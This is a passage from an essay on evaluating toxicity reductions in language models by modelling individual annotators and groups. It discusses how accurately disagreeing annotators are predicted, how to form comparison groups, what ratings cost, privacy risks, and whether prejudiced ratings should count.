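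The choice of judge also affects the score. Across 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52). If a research team scored its original model with one judge and the altered model with a newer one, it might report a reduction in toxicity that came from the change of judge.

### Whom the models predict well

One objection to predicting individuals is that most annotators rate too few texts for a model to learn their opinions. The usual remedy is what Xu and Jurgens describe as partial pooling. The model treats people as different but related, and uses information from others to fill the gaps in one person's record. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods use partial pooling.

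Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 15 prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they recorded how many texts the person had rated, how often other annotators disagreed with them, and how large the algorithms' errors were. The algorithms were not significantly worse at predicting annotators who had rated fewer texts. Lack of data therefore seems a smaller problem than critics feared, although the researchers did not test the effect of removing some of a person's ratings.

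Disagreement with others mattered much more. The mean squared error rose by 0.025 of the scale's squared range for each standard deviation by which an annotator's disagreement with others exceeded the average. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is an increase of 0.4. If the typical error is 1 point for an annotator with average disagreement, it would be about 1.2 points for an annotator one standard deviation above average. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

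This objection is more serious than the one about sparse data, because the models are least accurate for the people whose opinions an average already leaves out. Suppose group B is a minority, and a model's predictions for its members give 75% weight to their own opinion and 25% to group A's. The model would predict that group B objects to 22.5 outputs before the intervention and 13.75 afterwards, a reduction of 39%, when the members themselves see a reduction of 20%.

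Part of the pattern may be harmless. Some annotators disagree with others because they answer carelessly, and nobody can predict careless answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues' measure of disagreement doesn't separate careless annotators from those with unusual but stable opinions. Repeated ratings, as in disagreement deconvolution, could show how much of the extra error comes from each group.

Lowmanstone and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict the large improvement for Black annotators in *Jury Learning*. A model can predict a group's ratings much better than an ordinary classifier does and still predict the group's dissenting members worse than its typical ones. Lowmanstone and colleagues also did not test jury learning, and their algorithms used no demographic information. For now, predicted opinions are most useful for finding where groups might differ. A claim that a particular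 group saw less toxicity should rest on ratings by its members.

### Which groups to compare

In the invented example, each group consists of people who object to the same things. Researchers usually divide annotators by race, gender or politics instead, which can miss the disagreement. Suppose 60% of women belong to group A and 40% to group B, with the proportions reversed for men. Women would object to 26 outputs on average before the intervention and 10.6 afterwards, a reduction of 59%. For men the reduction would be 48%. Researchers could publish both figures and conclude that the intervention worked about equally well for everyone, without discovering that objections fell by 77% in group A and only 20% in group B.

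Demographic groups can be too coarse, and a model that relies on them may repeat stereotypes. Xu and Jurgens warn of this risk when a model has few ratings from a group. They also cite a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which language models trained with annotators' demographics seemed to learn more about particular annotators than about groups.

A better way to group people is by how they rate texts. Researchers could give everyone the same 20 or 30 texts, including friendly swearing, insults and veiled prejudice, and group people who answer alike. These texts should not be used to measure the intervention, because chance differences in the ratings would then help to create the groups and reappear as differences in the result. Researchers should also limit the number of groups and choose them before seeing the results, because among 20 groups for which an intervention changed nothing,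 about one would show a significant change by chance.

Demographic comparisons are still useful. If a company wants to know whether its model has become less hostile to Black users, Black readers are the right people to ask, even if they disagree among themselves.

### What it costs

Separate results for each group require more ratings, but perhaps fewer than researchers expect. Researchers can generate as many outputs from a language model as they want at little cost. They can estimate a group's average more efficiently by having one member rate each of many outputs than by having five members rate each of a few. With one rating per output from each group, measuring the change for groups A and B on 1,450 outputs per version would take 5,800 ratings. Kennedy and colleagues paid $7 for a batch of 26 comments in 2019, and at that price the ratings would cost about $1,600.

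The true cost would be higher. The median annotator took 49 minutes per batch, which works out to $8.57 an hour, and researchers today should probably pay more. Each person rates many outputs, so the ratings are not fully independent and the sample would have to be somewhat larger. Some outputs would also need several ratings, because one rating can't show how much people disagree about a particular text.

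Training data may also cost less than it seems. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues found that models trained on smaller datasets from annotators who shared a relevant identity could outperform models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned annotators.

These methods also put annotators' privacy at risk. Researchers have to collect annotators' sexual orientation or religion to form panels on that basis, and publishing every label makes annotators easier to identify. Gordon, Patel and colleagues regard this as an open problem and suggest at least telling annotators about the risk. Grouping annotators by their ratings has another advantage here because it requires less personal information, though a long record of someone's opinions can be revealing too.

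### Whose judgment should count

The hardest objection is that some annotators' ratings reflect prejudice. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that people with racist beliefs tend to find anti-Black posts less offensive. Others might call harmless African American English (AAE) toxic because they look down on it. Suppose three in ten people on a panel do this, and an intervention cuts the share of harmless AAE in a model's output from 20% to 5%. Their ratings alone would lower the panel's toxicity figure by 4.5 percentage points, even though the model was no less hostile to anyone. If every annotator counts equally, the model's score improves simply because it uses less AAE.

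One reply is that measuring opinions doesn't mean endorsing them. An opinion poll counts prejudiced voters too, and a statement such as "people who dislike AAE now object to less of the output" is true and may be useful. This is a good reason to report each group's result separately, but it doesn't justify averaging them, because any average requires choosing how much weight to give each group, even if the weights are equal.

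Gordon, Patel and colleagues want whoever deploys a classifier to choose openly whose judgments it reflects. They acknowledge that someone who selects racist panel members will get a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the panel's composition so that the people affected can challenge it. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), Gordon said that "it really matters who you ask". An ordinary classifier also reflects a choice of annotators, but its users rarely know who the annotators were.

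Thirteen of the 16 moderators who designed panels wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Only one reduced the representation of groups that might harm minorities. Most dealt with prejudice by adding other people to the panel rather than excluding anyone.

There are two reasons to give more weight to the ratings of people targeted by hostile text. They may understand the text better than others do, which would make their ratings better evidence of what it means. They may also have a stronger claim to be heard because they suffer the harm. Only the first reason is weaker when the text's meaning is plain to everyone. Neither reason shows that members of a targeted group are always right, and they often disagree with one another.

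Critics can still object that a panel lets a company avoid responsibility by saying that the jury decided. Gordon, Patel and colleagues raise this risk themselves and insist that the organisation remains accountable. Publishing the panel doesn't settle whether its composition is fair. Xu and Jurgens find that most research in this area reports differences between groups without saying which would be unfair. They recommend borrowing explicit standards from work on fairness in machine learning.

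Researchers could judge an intervention by the group that benefits least. In the invented example, they would then report a reduction of 20%, and only if a larger sample confirmed it. This rule protects group B from being outvoted, but it gives the same protection to every group that researchers include. If one group consisted of people who call AAE toxic, an intervention that removed insults and preserved the dialect might count as a failure. To avoid that, someone would have to decide that objecting to the dialect is not a complaint about toxicity, and give a reason that doesn't depend on how many people share the objection.
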